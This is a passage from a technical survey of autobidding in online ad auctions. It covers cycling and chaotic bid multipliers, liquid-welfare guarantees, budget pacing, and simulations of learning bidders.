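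The equilibrium that the agents reach may still be a bad one for one of them. Take the market with slots A and B from the second section, where each advertiser values its favourite slot at 2 and the other at 1. While each wins its favourite, the slacks are $U_1=2-m_2$ and $U_2=2-m_1$, so multipliers of 2 and 2 are an equilibrium. But the gap between the multipliers obeys

$$\frac{d(m_1-m_2)}{dt}=m_1-m_2,$$

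which means that it grows exponentially.

If the agents start with multipliers of 2.005 and 1.995, agent 2 pays slightly too much and lowers its multiplier. That makes agent 1's slot cheaper, so agent 1 raises its multiplier, which makes agent 2's slot even more expensive. After about five units of time, the multipliers are 2.67 and 1.33, and the two agents tie on slot B. Both multipliers then fall until they reach 2 and 1. The initial difference of half a percent leaves advertiser 1 with both slots and advertiser 2 with none.

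### Three advertisers in a ring

The three-advertiser market resembles a game of rock-paper-scissors:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to advertiser 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

While each advertiser wins the slot it values at 2, the other interested advertiser sets the price:

$$U_1=2-m_3,\qquad U_2=2-m_1,\qquad U_3=2-m_2.$$

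The agents are in equilibrium when all three multipliers equal 2, but they move away from it. If agent 1 raises its multiplier, agent 2 pays more and lowers its own. Slot 3 then becomes cheaper, so agent 3 raises its multiplier. This makes slot 1 more expensive, so agent 1 lowers its multiplier, and each change then repeats in the opposite direction. Solving the three equations shows that the multipliers spiral outwards, and that a small disturbance grows about 38-fold with each turn of the spiral.

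The spiral stops growing when one agent's multiplier reaches twice another's. The agent with the higher multiplier then starts to win part of a slot that it values at only 1, at a price far above 1, which uses up its slack. The table shows one full turn of the resulting cycle for the values above, with tied agents sharing a slot in whatever proportion keeps them tied.

| Time | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ | What happens next |
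|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.13 | 1.57 | 1.15 | Agents 1 and 2 tie on slot 2 and overspend, so both come down; agent 3 has slack and goes up |
| 1.8 | 2.19 | 1.09 | 2.37 | Each agent wins its own slot; agent 3 keeps rising and makes slot 1 too dear for agent 1 |
| 2.6 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 3.13 | Agents 3 and 1 tie on slot 1 and come down; agent 2 goes up |
| 4.3 | 1.09 | 2.37 | 2.19 | Agent 2 keeps rising and makes slot 3 too dear for agent 3 |
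| 5.2 | 1.15 | 3.13 | 1.57 | Agents 2 and 3 tie on slot 3 and come down; agent 1 goes up |
| 6.9 | 2.37 | 2.19 | 1.09 | Agent 1 keeps rising and makes slot 2 too dear for agent 2 |
| 7.8 | 3.13 | 1.57 | 1.15 | The cycle starts again |

Every multiplier returns to its starting value, so all three agents meet their targets exactly over each turn.

With fixed values, the path depends on how the auction resolves ties. Paes Leme and colleagues therefore simulated a smooth version, drawing each value from a distribution around its average. Paths from three random starting points all approached the same cycle. The two-agent proof doesn't extend to three dimensions because it relies on a cycle enclosing an area that must stay the same size. A cycle there encloses no volume, so damping can shrink every volume and still leave a cycle.

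The cycle also occurs without return-on-spend targets and under more than one update rule. Yang and colleagues put budget-limited utility maximizers into the same ring, with controllers that raise a multiplier when spending is below the allowance, and the multipliers cycled. They also cycled when agents updated once per round by mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the budget rule from the first section. In these simulations, every advertiser's regret kept growing with the number of auctions.

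### Larger rings

Whether a ring cycles depends on how many advertisers it has. In a ring of four, agents 1 and 3 can have low multipliers while agents 2 and 4 have high ones, or the other way round. Either pattern sustains itself because an agent with a high multiplier pushes the next one's down, and an agent with a low multiplier lets the next one's rise. In simulations, the four multipliers settled into one of these two patterns depending on where they started, a property called bistability. A ring with an odd number of advertisers cannot alternate this way, and a simulated ring of five cycled as the ring of three did.

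Paes Leme and colleagues borrowed this idea from synthetic biology, where a repressilator is a loop of genes that each suppress the next. The analogy is approximate because a gene in such a loop only suppresses its neighbour, whereas an agent that raises its bid sometimes helps a rival by taking away a slot on which the rival was losing money. This effect is small for the agent that usually wins the slot when the values are as far apart as 2 and 1.

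Coupling several rings produces more complicated movement. In one simulation of nine advertisers in three rings of three, the first ring pushed down the second, and the second and third pushed down each other. The multipliers moved quasi-periodically, combining two rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio, so their path never repeats exactly. The motion is still regular, and someone who knew both rhythms could predict it far ahead.

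### Copying other systems

Paes Leme and colleagues also proved two general results. The first is that multipliers can reproduce any solution of a linear system $dx/dt=Ax$ over any finite period, after a change of scale. The construction uses slots that agent $i$ values twice as much as agent $k$ does. Agent $i$ wins such a slot and pays agent $k$'s bid, so agent $i$'s slack falls in proportion to $m_k$. Extra agents with fixed multipliers supply the constants.

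A rival's bid can only push an agent's slack down in this way, while a general linear system also contains variables that push each other up. Paes Leme and colleagues get around this limitation by adding variables. To make two multipliers trace a circle, for example, they use four variables, two of which are mirror images of the other two. The resulting market has 6 advertisers and 26 slots.

That circle is unstable. Its four main agents form a ring, which tends towards one of two resting points. If their multipliers start slightly too high and slightly too low in alternation around the ring, the error grows by a factor of $e$ per unit of time. An error of 0.001 grows to the circle's radius of 0.4 in about six units, less than one lap. The theorem therefore establishes that such paths exist, but not that agents starting nearby would follow them.

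The second result concerns logic circuits and is sturdier. The previous section described markets whose equilibria encode circuits of NOT and NOR gates, and here the controllers themselves carry out the computation. An output agent wants two slots:

- It values the cheap slot at 3.375, and the highest multiplier among the input agents sets its price.
- It values the expensive slot at 2.25, and the price is fixed at 3.375.

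With these values, which are one choice that satisfies the paper's conditions, the agent acts as a NOR gate. If all inputs are at 1.5, the cheap slot leaves a slack of 1.875. The expensive slot costs 1.125 more than it is worth, so the agent can afford both, and its multiplier climbs to a ceiling of 3. If any input is at 3, the cheap slot leaves a slack of only 0.375, which is not enough to cover the expensive slot, so the multiplier falls back to 1.5, where the agent no longer outbids the fixed price.

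For any network of such gates, the stable equilibria of the corresponding market match one for one with the consistent assignments of true and false. If the network has no loops, the multipliers reach the right answer from almost every starting point. If it has loops and no consistent assignment, as with three NOT gates in a ring, the multipliers never settle unless they start exactly on an unstable equilibrium. Deciding whether a network has a consistent assignment is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether one of these markets has a stable equilibrium. A platform therefore can't expect a quick, general test of whether a market will settle.

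### First-price payments as a brake

In a first-price auction, the same rule always converges in the smooth version. An agent with multiplier $m$ pays $m$ times the value of everything it wins, so its slack is $(1-m)$ times that value. Whatever the rivals do, the slack is positive when $m$ is below 1 and negative when $m$ is above 1, so every multiplier moves to 1. However, a single multiplier is not generally the best way to bid in a first-price auction.

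Paes Leme and colleagues also tried mixtures in which the winner pays a share $\lambda$ of the second-highest bid and a share $1-\lambda$ of its own bid. In a simulated market of two coupled rings, the multipliers settled once $\lambda$ fell to about 0.85. The single ring of three shows where a threshold like this comes from. Agent 1's slack is now

$$U_1=2-\lambda m_3-2(1-\lambda)m_1.$$

Near equilibrium, the ring amplifies disturbances at a rate of $\lambda/2$, and the agent's payment of its own bid damps them at a rate of $2(1-\lambda)$. These rates are equal at $\lambda=0.8$, so a payment rule that is 80% second-price is enough to stop this cycle. Both thresholds come from particular markets, and other markets could need a larger first-price share.

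### Chaos in continuous time

The 2024 results showed only quasi-periodic motion, which is predictable. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) builds a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit with three changing quantities that is a standard example of chaos. A chaotic system stays within bounds, but small differences between two paths grow exponentially until the paths are unrelated.

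The obstacle from the linear case also arises here. In Chua's circuit, a rise in one voltage pushes another voltage up, but competing bidders push each other's slack down. The earlier trick of mixing the variables doesn't work here, because the circuit contains a nonlinear term that depends on a single voltage, and mixing would spread that term over several variables.

Anagnostides and colleagues instead gave an agent with multiplier $m$ a partner whose multiplier $\bar m$ stays close to $3-m$. They call this gadget continuous negation, and it has two parts, both scaled by a large number $\lambda$ (unrelated to the payment share above):

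1. The partner always wins a slot that it values at $1.95\lambda$ and the original agent values at $\lambda$. It pays $\lambda m$, which leaves a slack of $1.95\lambda-\lambda m$.
2. The partner also faces a continuous range of slots, each worth 1, with reserve prices from 1.05 to 2. The slots are spread so that a multiplier of $\bar m$ wins a combined loss of $\lambda(\bar m-1.05)$.

Adding the two gives

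$$\frac{d\bar m}{dt}=\lambda\,(3-m-\bar m).$$

This equation pulls $\bar m$ back toward $3-m$, and does so faster when $\lambda$ is larger. The original agent never wins the shared slot, so its partner doesn't affect it. If agent $i$ pays a price set by agent $j$'s partner, a rise in $m_j$ lowers that partner's bid and increases agent $i$'s slack, which provides the positive influence the construction was missing. Additional slots with reserve prices reproduce the nonlinear term.

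Anagnostides and colleagues proved that this method can imitate a broad class of systems, including Chua's circuit, with an error in the direction of movement that is as small as one likes. But a small error in direction does not guarantee that the market inherits the chaos, as they point out themselves. They checked that part numerically, in two ways:

- They measured how fast two nearly identical paths separate when $\lambda=100$. The average growth rate was about 0.142 per unit of time, so a small difference doubles roughly every five units. An error in the eighth decimal place would reach the first decimal place in a little over 110 units.
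- In 1997 Zbigniew Galias proved with a computer's help that Chua's circuit itself is chaotic. His proof rests on a geometric condition about where certain regions land when the path returns to a fixed plane. Anagnostides and colleagues plotted these regions for their market and found that the condition held for values of $\lambda$ considerably larger than 100. They did not carry out the rigorous error bounds that would turn the plot into a proof.

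The evidence for chaos in continuous time is therefore strong but not a complete proof. Chaos has been proved in discrete time, although for less realistic controllers.

### How the step size turns convergence into chaos

Real controllers update in steps, and a common rule multiplies each multiplier by a factor that depends on slack:

$$m_i\ \leftarrow\ m_i\,e^{\eta U_i(m)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ determines how strongly the agent reacts. Take the two-advertiser market with values 2 and 1 again, and suppose both agents start from the same multiplier $m$. Each wins its favourite slot at a price of $m$, so both have a slack of $2-m$ and both move to the same new multiplier:

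$$m\ \leftarrow\ m\,e^{\eta(2-m)}.$$

The case of two agents and two slots reduces to an equation in one variable, which biologists know as the Ricker model. It describes a fish population that grows when small and crashes when too large. Here 2 corresponds to the population the environment can sustain, and $2\eta$ to the growth rate.

At the equilibrium of 2, the slope of the right-hand side is $1-2\eta$, so each round multiplies a small error by about that factor. The error shrinks only if $\eta$ is below 1. The table shows five rounds from a starting multiplier of 1.5.

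| $\eta$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 1.71 | 2.22 | 1.82 | 2.14 | Overshoots by less and less, settles at 2 |
| 1.1 | 2.60 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 1.19 | 2.90 | Alternates between about 1 and 3 |
| 1.5 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 4.83 | 0.07 | 1.25 | No visible pattern |

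At $\eta=1.5$, starting the multiplier at 1.501 instead of 1.5 makes little difference for the first ten rounds. After 18 rounds, however, the multiplier is 4.0 in one run and 2.2 in the other.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a cycle of exactly three rounds exists when $\eta$ is at least $\ln 5\approx 1.61$. A 1975 theorem by Li and Yorke shows that an equation of this kind with a cycle of three also has cycles of every other length, and infinitely many starting points whose paths keep drawing close together and separating again. These starting points could be so rare that a random start would miss them, so Anagnostides and colleagues also used known results on the Ricker model to show a stronger form of sensitivity to the starting point.

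The logistic map, another textbook example of chaos, needs only one agent. Suppose it faces slots worth 1 each, with reserve prices spread evenly upwards from zero. With multiplier $m$ it wins every slot whose reserve price is below $m$, which gives it a slack of

$$\int_0^m(1-p)\,dp=m-\frac{m^2}{2}.$$

If the agent adds $\eta$ times its slack to its multiplier in each round, then substituting $r=1+\eta$ and $x=\frac{r-1}{2r}m$ turns the update into

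$$x\ \leftarrow\ r\,x(1-x).$$

The logistic map settles when $r$ is between 1 and 3 and is chaotic for most values between about 3.57 and 4. The agent here has no rivals, so the chaos comes entirely from a controller that reacts too strongly to its own slack. A platform could avoid it by choosing a smaller step.

### How much depends on the construction

The discrete results are the easiest to dismiss. They need large steps, and the two-agent version needs both agents to have exactly the same multiplier, because any difference between them grows, as it does in continuous time. The multiplier also takes values such as 0.07, although an agent with a return target gains nothing by bidding below its value. Anagnostides and colleagues found that the chaos disappears if the agents never go below 1. At $\eta=1.5$ the multiplier then alternates between 1 and 4.48, so it still doesn't settle but is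 easy to predict. The chaos also vanished in their simulations when the agents in this market added $\eta$ times the slack instead of multiplying by a factor.

The continuous-time results don't share these weaknesses. Anagnostides and colleagues attribute the chaos to the bidding rule itself rather than to step size, because their model is the limit as the steps become infinitely small. Their construction also keeps every multiplier in the circuit between 1.05 and 1.95, so no agent bids below its value. The three-advertiser cycle also comes from the rule itself, so it survives small steps. If agents add $\eta$ times their slack, cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens one cycle from about 78 rounds to 775, but the multipliers cover the same range. When Yang and colleagues made the steps smaller for longer campaigns, in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, the losses from the cycle still grew in proportion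 to the number of auctions.

A more serious objection is that researchers designed all these markets to cycle or become chaotic. The chaotic one requires some slots to be worth a hundred times more than others and reserve prices to follow a precise formula, which no real market would have. But Chua's circuit stays chaotic over a broad range of component values, so the market's values would not have to be exact.

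The ring of three is much easier to imagine in practice. It needs only that each slot has one advertiser who values it far more than the runner-up does, and that the links between winners and the runners-up who set their prices form a loop. Afiouni and Kroer warn about such wide margins when advertisers have budgets. Closer competition would weaken the effect.

There is a little evidence on how often bids cycle in markets that were not designed to produce cycles. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) reports simulations in which bidders use feedback from the auction to adjust their bids toward a profit target. With one type of feedback, based on a generalization of second-price payments, bids cycled in over 8% of the cases with three bidders, and far less often with more bidders. The setting differs from autobidding in several ways, and some of the cycles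 may occur because bidders could change their bids only in steps of a tenth of their value.

The models also assume perfect predictions and recurring slots, which limits what they imply about real platforms. Campaigns start and stop, so the market might change before a cycle that takes weeks can finish. The 2024 and 2026 constructions don't specify how long a cycle takes, so a platform can't tell from them whether it would be an hour or a month. Noise could also help bids settle, as it did for the tied bidders in the first-price rule of Borgs and colleagues.

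## The view that a market can work well without settling

Even if a market's bids cycle forever, most of its slots may still go to advertisers who value them highly. Some researchers therefore study the total value the market delivers instead of whether it converges. For several pacing rules, they have proved that this total is at least about half of the best possible, whether or not the multipliers settle. No stronger guarantee is possible even for a market in equilibrium.

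### Liquid welfare

Adding up what every slot is worth to its winner gives a poor measure of total value when advertisers have constraints. An advertiser with a tiny budget and a very high value per click would dominate the sum, although it could never pay for what it values. Dobzinski and Paes Leme proposed liquid welfare in 2014 to correct this, and it has become the standard measure. If advertiser $i$ has budget $B_i$ and return target $r_i$, and the slots it wins are worth $V_i$, then

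$$\text{liquid welfare}=\sum_i\min\Big\{B_i,\ \frac{V_i}{r_i}\Big\}.$$

Each term in liquid welfare is the most an advertiser could pay for its slots without breaking a constraint. Suppose A has a budget of 100 dollars and wins slots worth 300 dollars, while B wants 2 dollars of sales per dollar spent and wins slots worth 120 dollars. A contributes 100 and B contributes 60, so liquid welfare is 160. If one of A's slots, worth 50 to A and 30 to B, went to B instead, A would still contribute 100, B would contribute 75, and liquid welfare would rise to 175.

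An advertiser that meets its constraints never pays more than its term in the sum, so the platform's revenue is at most the liquid welfare. The proofs below all use this bound.

The price of anarchy is the largest ratio, across all markets, of the best possible liquid welfare to the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, every equilibrium delivers at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, and in some markets the worst equilibrium delivers hardly more than half.

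### Why an equilibrium delivers at least half

The bad case can occur with only two advertisers. The market with slots X and Y from the section on computing equilibria is an example with return targets. When advertiser 1 gets X for free, it spends its slack of 1 on Y, and the total is 1.01 instead of 2.

An equilibrium can also be inefficient when advertisers have budgets. In a market similar to one that Fikioris and Tardos (2022) use for first-price auctions in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, 1,000 identical slots are each worth 1 dollar to advertiser 1 and 1 cent to advertiser 2, and each advertiser has a budget of 10 dollars. The best allocation gives 10 slots to advertiser 1 and 990 to advertiser 2, for a liquid welfare of 10 + 9.90 = 19.90 dollars. In equilibrium, advertiser 2 bids its full cent, and advertiser 1 wins all 1,000 slots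 at a cent each, spending exactly its budget. Liquid welfare is then 10 dollars.

*Autobidding with Constraints*, the 2019 paper behind the single-multiplier formula, proved that second-price equilibria never do worse than half. Dütting and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Divide all values by the return targets, and compare the equilibrium with the best allocation slot by slot:

1. If the advertiser who should have the slot wins it, the slot's value counts in full.
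2. If that advertiser loses, it did so while bidding at least its value, because multipliers are at least 1 under a return target. The winner therefore paid at least that value.
3. Adding up all the slots, welfare plus revenue is at least the best possible welfare.
4. No advertiser pays more in total than its slots are worth to it, so revenue is at most welfare. Welfare is therefore at least half of the best possible.

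In the market with X and Y, welfare of 1.01 plus revenue of 1 makes 2.01, just above the best possible 2.

These steps require only that advertisers bid at least their value and that their payments stay within value over the whole period, so the multipliers don't have to settle. The ring of three advertisers that Paes Leme and colleagues built meets both conditions, since its multipliers stay above 1 and every advertiser meets its target over each cycle. The same proof therefore guarantees that the cycling market delivers at least 3 of a possible 6. Its actual average over a full cycle is much higher, about 5.7, or 94% of the best, because the only losses occur while two advertisers share a slot that one values at 1 and the other at 2.

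### Budgets without convergence

The argument is harder to make when agents have budgets, because an agent short of money bids below its value and can lose a slot to a rival who pays very little. In equilibrium this does no harm, because an agent that lowers its bids spends its whole budget and contributes as much as it can. But when multipliers keep changing, an agent might lower its bids at the wrong times and finish with money left over.

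*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that the budget rule from the first section limits the loss when bids do not settle. Under this rule, an agent bids $v/(1+\mu)$ and adjusts $\mu$ to keep its spending near its allowance per auction. Each agent sees only its own values, bids, wins and payments, and agents may use different step sizes. Values are drawn at random for each auction, independently of earlier auctions, but within one auction they may be correlated across advertisers in any way, as they are when several shops want the same customer.

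The result holds for core auctions, in which no group of bidders could make a better deal with the seller, given the bids they submitted. These include first-price auctions, second-price auctions and the generalized second-price auctions used on search pages.

The key step is the bookkeeping that the first section used for return targets, now applied to budgets. As long as $\mu$ stays above zero, every change in it records a gap between spending and allowance, so over any such stretch

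$$\mu_{\text{end}}-\mu_{\text{start}}=\eta\,\big(\text{spending}-\text{number of auctions}\times\text{allowance}\big).$$

An agent with an allowance of 2 dollars per auction and a step size of 0.1 starts at $\mu=0$. It pays 5, 0, 3 and 0 dollars in four auctions, which moves $\mu$ to 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and back to 0. It has spent 8 dollars, exactly four allowances. Any agent whose $\mu$ leaves zero and returns has spent its allowance on average, however much $\mu$ swings in between.

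The rest of the proof combines this with the argument for equilibria:

1. An agent whose slots are worth at least its budget contributes the whole budget, and no allocation could make it contribute more.
2. Any other agent gets value worth at least its allowance, on average, during the stretches when $\mu$ is above zero, because it never pays more than a slot is worth. The best allocation cannot credit it with more than its allowance per auction on average either.
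3. When $\mu$ is zero, the agent bids its full value. If it loses a slot it should have had, other advertisers' payments make up for the loss.
4. Welfare plus revenue is therefore close to the best possible welfare or above it, and revenue is at most welfare.

One gap remains. An agent might have $\mu=0$ in just those auctions where the best allocation would have given it unusually valuable slots, so that its losses there exceed what step 2 allows for. But past outcomes determine $\mu$ before the new values arrive, so this can happen only by chance, and chance evens out over many auctions. The price is an error term. With $n$ agents, $T$ auctions and a highest value of $\bar v$,

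$$\text{expected liquid welfare}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(\text{best possible})-O\big(n\bar v\sqrt{T\log(\bar v nT)}\big).$$

The best possible outcome is the most any allocation could achieve, even one chosen by someone who knew every value and budget. A later version of the paper extends the result to three other families of update rules, and different agents may use different ones.

### Budgets and return targets together

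Most of the products described in the first section let an advertiser set both constraints. Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues (2023), in *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, give each agent two multipliers, $\mu^R$ for the return target and $\mu^B$ for the budget. The agent bids $v/(1+\mu)$ with whichever is larger, which means the lower of the two bids, and then updates both from the one outcome it observes:

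$$\mu^R\leftarrow\mu^R-\eta_R\,(v x-\gamma p),\qquad \mu^B\leftarrow\mu^B-\eta_B\,(\rho-p).$$

Here $v$ is the most the agent may bid for the slot, $x$ is 1 if it won and 0 if not, $p$ is its payment, $\rho$ is the allowance per auction, and $\gamma$ is the highest permitted bid divided by the target.

Suppose an advertiser wants clicks at 2 dollars on average, will pay at most 10 dollars for any one of them, and has a large budget. Then $\gamma=5$, and $\mu^R$ starts at 4, which gives a bid of 2 dollars. If the agent buys a click for 1.50 dollars and the step size is 0.1, $\mu^R$ drops to 3.75 and the bid rises to 2.11 dollars. If the next click costs 2.10 dollars, $\mu^R$ goes back up to 3.80 and the bid falls to 2.08 dollars. The agent bids above 2 dollars only after it has saved money on clicks bought for less than that. As the savings run out, its bid returns to 2 dollars, and a bid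 of 2 dollars cannot break the target. Both constraints therefore hold with certainty, whatever the rivals do.

The guarantee is again half of the best possible liquid welfare, minus an error term of the same size as before. Since $\mu^R$ never exceeds its starting value, an agent that bids below its target-adjusted value must be following its budget multiplier, so the argument for budgets applies. At all other times it bids at least that value, and the argument for return targets applies. The guarantee covers first-price auctions, second-price auctions and anything in between.

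In simulations with 16 agents and 9,000 auctions, the multipliers did not always settle. Lucier and colleagues found that liquid welfare was high compared with that of simpler algorithms, whether or not the multipliers settled.

### Other learners and other kinds of agent

These theorems require every agent to run a particular type of rule. In second-price auctions, it is not enough for every agent to learn well, as a counterexample from Gaitonde and colleagues shows. Suppose there are 1,000 slots, each worth 1 dollar to both advertisers. Advertiser 1 has 10 dollars and bids 1 dollar every time. Advertiser 2 has 1,000 dollars and bids nothing, so Advertiser 1 wins every slot for free. If Advertiser 2 is a utility maximizer, it has no regret, because each slot would have cost it the full 1 dollar it was worth. Liquid welfare is 10 dollars out of a possible 1,000. The budget rule prevents this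 outcome, because an agent that has spent nothing bids its full value.

In first-price auctions, a market can work well without settling if each agent has low regret, meaning that it does about as well as the best fixed multiplier would have done against the same rival bids. If a slot sells at a high price, the revenue counts towards welfare. If it sells at a low price, the advertiser who should have won it could have bought it at a profit, and an agent with low regret must have made about that much profit somewhere. Fikioris and Tardos use this reasoning to guarantee about 41% of the best liquid welfare for any mixture of learning algorithms and any sequence of values.

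That condition is hard to meet when an adversary may choose values and prices. Fikioris and Tardos's algorithm for this setting gets within a factor $T/B$ of the best fixed multiplier, where $T$ is the number of auctions and $B$ is the budget measured in units of the highest value. If the budget covers one auction in ten at that value, the factor is 10, and the guaranteed share of liquid welfare falls to about a tenth.

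For agents already in equilibrium, the guaranteed share depends on what they want and how freely they can bid. Aggarwal and colleagues collect the known bounds:

| Auction | Agents | Guaranteed share of the best liquid welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Value maximizers, one multiplier each | 50% |
| First-price | Value maximizers with return targets, free to bid separately on each slot | 50% |
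| First-price | A mixture of value and utility maximizers with return targets | About 46% |
| First-price | Value maximizers with return targets, one multiplier each | 100% |
| Generalized second-price | Value maximizers free to bid separately on each slot | None |

The 100% follows from the previous section's result that every multiplier goes to 1 in a first-price auction with return targets. Each slot then goes to the advertiser with the highest ratio of value to return target.

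### How weak the floor is

A guarantee of half the optimal liquid welfare still allows large losses in a market this size. US advertisers spent over 123 billion dollars on programmatically traded display ads in 2022, according to figures that Fikioris and Tardos cite. Liquid welfare is at least as large as spending, so a market of that size could miss more than 123 billion dollars of value and still satisfy the theorem.

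The error term weakens the guarantee further. With 1,000 advertisers, the bound in Gaitonde and colleagues' proof guarantees nothing until about 24 million auctions have run, even if every slot is worth the highest possible value to some advertiser. After a billion auctions, it guarantees about 42%. The real shortfall is probably much smaller, because the proof treats each advertiser as if it might win at the highest value in every auction.

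Defenders of this view can reply that settling would not improve the worst-case guarantee. Equilibria can also achieve as little as half the optimum, and Anagnostides and colleagues proved that reliably finding much better ones is NP-hard. I think this reply is right about guarantees, but it compares the worst case for equilibria with the worst case for moving bids. In a particular market, the equilibrium might reach the optimum while the moving bids fall far short of it. The ring of three has such a gap, though only of about 6%.

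A better reply is that typical losses should be far from the worst case, but there is little evidence for this. Gaitonde and colleagues simulated the budget rule and three alternatives on about 2.4 million auctions from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform. Within each auction format, total liquid welfare differed by only about 1% between the best and worst rules. But they report welfare in normalized units, so the results show how the rules compare with each other, not how close any of them comes to the best possible welfare.

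A platform can also improve the worst case by setting reserve prices. In the market with X and Y, advertiser 1 can afford to overpay for Y only because X is free. A reserve price of 0.80 on X would cut its slack to 0.20, too little to cover the loss of 0.99 on Y, and Y would go to advertiser 2. Aggarwal and colleagues report a general version of this result for advertisers with return targets. If the platform's estimate of each value is never too high and at most 20% too low, reserve prices guarantee about 83% of the best possible, and reserves combined with a bonus added to each bid guarantee 90%. These bounds also hold without an equilibrium, as long as agents meet their constraints and avoid plainly inferior bids, such as bids below value.

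Advertisers may not welcome reserve prices as a remedy, because a reserve at 80% of an advertiser's value gives the platform most of the advertiser's surplus. It also encourages the advertiser to overstate its return target, which would make its value look lower.

### What the total leaves out

Liquid welfare is a sum over the whole market, so if one of 1,000 equally large advertisers wins nothing all year, the total falls by a tenth of a percent. In the example with 1,000 slots, advertiser 2 wins nothing in an equilibrium that meets the guarantee.

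The measure also doesn't reflect how well an advertiser spends its budget. In the same example, advertiser 1 contributes 10 dollars to the measure whether it wins 10 slots or 1,000, although it gets 1,000 dollars of value for its money in the supposedly worse outcome and only 10 in the supposedly best one. The proof has the same limitation because it treats any agent that spends its budget on slots worth at least that much as fully successful. An agent that gets one dollar of value for each dollar it spends therefore passes, even if a better agent would have got three.

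Both groups therefore prove separate results about individual regret, but against an unusual benchmark. Gaitonde and colleagues compare the agent with a perfect pacing sequence, which in each auction uses the multiplier at which expected spending equals the allowance, or bids full value if even that would spend less. Lucier and colleagues do the same with both constraints and take the lower of the two resulting bids. Both benchmarks keep the rivals' bids as they actually were.

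Perfect pacing, the benchmark here, does not allow an agent to save money for later. Suppose an agent has 100 dollars for two days, with 100 slots a day at about 1 dollar each. The slots are worth 2 dollars each on the first day and 10 on the second. Perfect pacing spends 50 dollars a day and gets a total value of about 600. With a single multiplier low enough to win nothing on the first day, the agent spends its whole budget on the second and gets 1,000. An agent with no regret against perfect pacing could therefore get 40% less value than one fixed multiplier would have.

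The guarantees use the weaker benchmark because no algorithm can match the best fixed multiplier when future prices may be anything. An agent cannot know whether saving its money will let it buy something better later. When conditions do not change, the two benchmarks coincide for value maximizers, but the guarantees are still loose. Ignoring constants, the bound on regret after a million auctions is about 3% of the total for budgets alone and about 18% with both constraints. If all agents run the same rule at the same speed, the bounds no longer limit an individual agent's regret.

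## The view that agents can learn to bid from data alone

Unlike the bidding rules in the earlier sections, black-box learning has neither the auction format nor the constraint built in. The best evidence that it can work comes from small simulated auctions without budgets, in which several generic learners came close to equilibrium while bidding against one another. At platform scale, researchers train neural networks on logs and in simulators, and the newest networks score higher than older ones. But the rivals in those tests do not learn, so the scores are weak evidence about whether a market full of such agents would settle into equilibrium.

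### What theory promises a single learner

In a first-price auction, an agent has to learn how often each possible bid would win. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an advertiser that values every slot at 50 cents and wants at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. The highest rival bid is either zero or 1 dollar, with equal probability. If the agent always bids zero, it wins half the slots for free (ties count as wins) and gets 25 cents of value per auction, but its constraint would let it spend up to that amount. If it bids 1 dollar in a third of the auctions and zero in the rest, it wins two thirds of the slots, getting 33 cents of value per auction and paying 33 cents.

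Deng and colleagues prove that the best way to mix bids depends on a single number, roughly the value that the last dollar spent has to bring in. In a second-price auction, that number translates directly into a multiplier. In a first-price auction, the agent also needs the distribution of rival bids to turn it into a bid. Their algorithms estimate this distribution along the way, and the regret depends on what the agent can observe:

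- If it sees the highest competing bid after each auction, it can restart from time to time with a better estimate. Its regret then grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ auctions.
- If it learns only whether it won, it has to spend some auctions on test bids. Its regret then grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$.

Over a million auctions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second rate allows a loss of about 3% of the total, compared with 0.1% for the first. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because no algorithm that sees only wins and losses can do better than $T^{2/3}$. Deng and colleagues also build the payment rule and the form of the constraint into their algorithms, so a true black-box learner faces an even harder task.

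Both rates require slot values and rival bids to be independent draws from distributions that never change. Rivals that are learning violate this condition because their bids change over time.

An agent without a budget or a target can manage without the condition. Some generic learners have low regret against any sequence of rival bids, compared with the best fixed bid, because each auction stands alone and a mistake in one costs nothing in the next. A budget removes this protection. Take the agent from the previous section that has 100 dollars for two days, with 100 slots a day at 1 dollar each. Today's slots are worth 2 dollars each, but tomorrow's may now be worth either 10 dollars or nothing. If the agent spends $s$ dollars today, it falls short of the best result in hindsight by

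$$200-2s\ \text{ if tomorrow's slots are worthless,}\qquad 8s\ \text{ if they are worth 10 dollars.}$$

The best compromise is to spend 20 dollars today, which leads to a loss of 160 either way. Doubling the budget and the number of slots doubles the loss, so regret grows in proportion to the number of auctions under any algorithm. Past data helps only if it shows which kind of tomorrow is more likely. A return-on-spend target links auctions similarly, because exceeding the target on cheap slots lets the agent buy expensive ones later.

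Rivals in a real market are neither random nor hostile, so theory about a single learner can't establish how several learners affect one another. Most of the evidence on that comes from simulations.

### Generic learners bidding against one another

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, tested whether generic learners reach equilibrium when every bidder is learning. Three bidders compete in 10 million successive auctions, each for one slot, under first-price or second-price rules. For every auction, the simulation draws each bidder a new value from 21 levels, running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Bids come from the same levels, and the reserve price is 0.05. A bidder never sees its rivals' values or bids. It keeps a separate learner for each value level, and each learner uses only the bids it has tried and what they earned.

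The study compares three standard learning algorithms:

- Epsilon-greedy chooses the bid with the best average result so far in 95% of auctions and a random bid in the other 5%.
- Exp3 gives every bid a probability and raises the probability of bids that do well. A good result counts for more if the agent rarely tries that bid.
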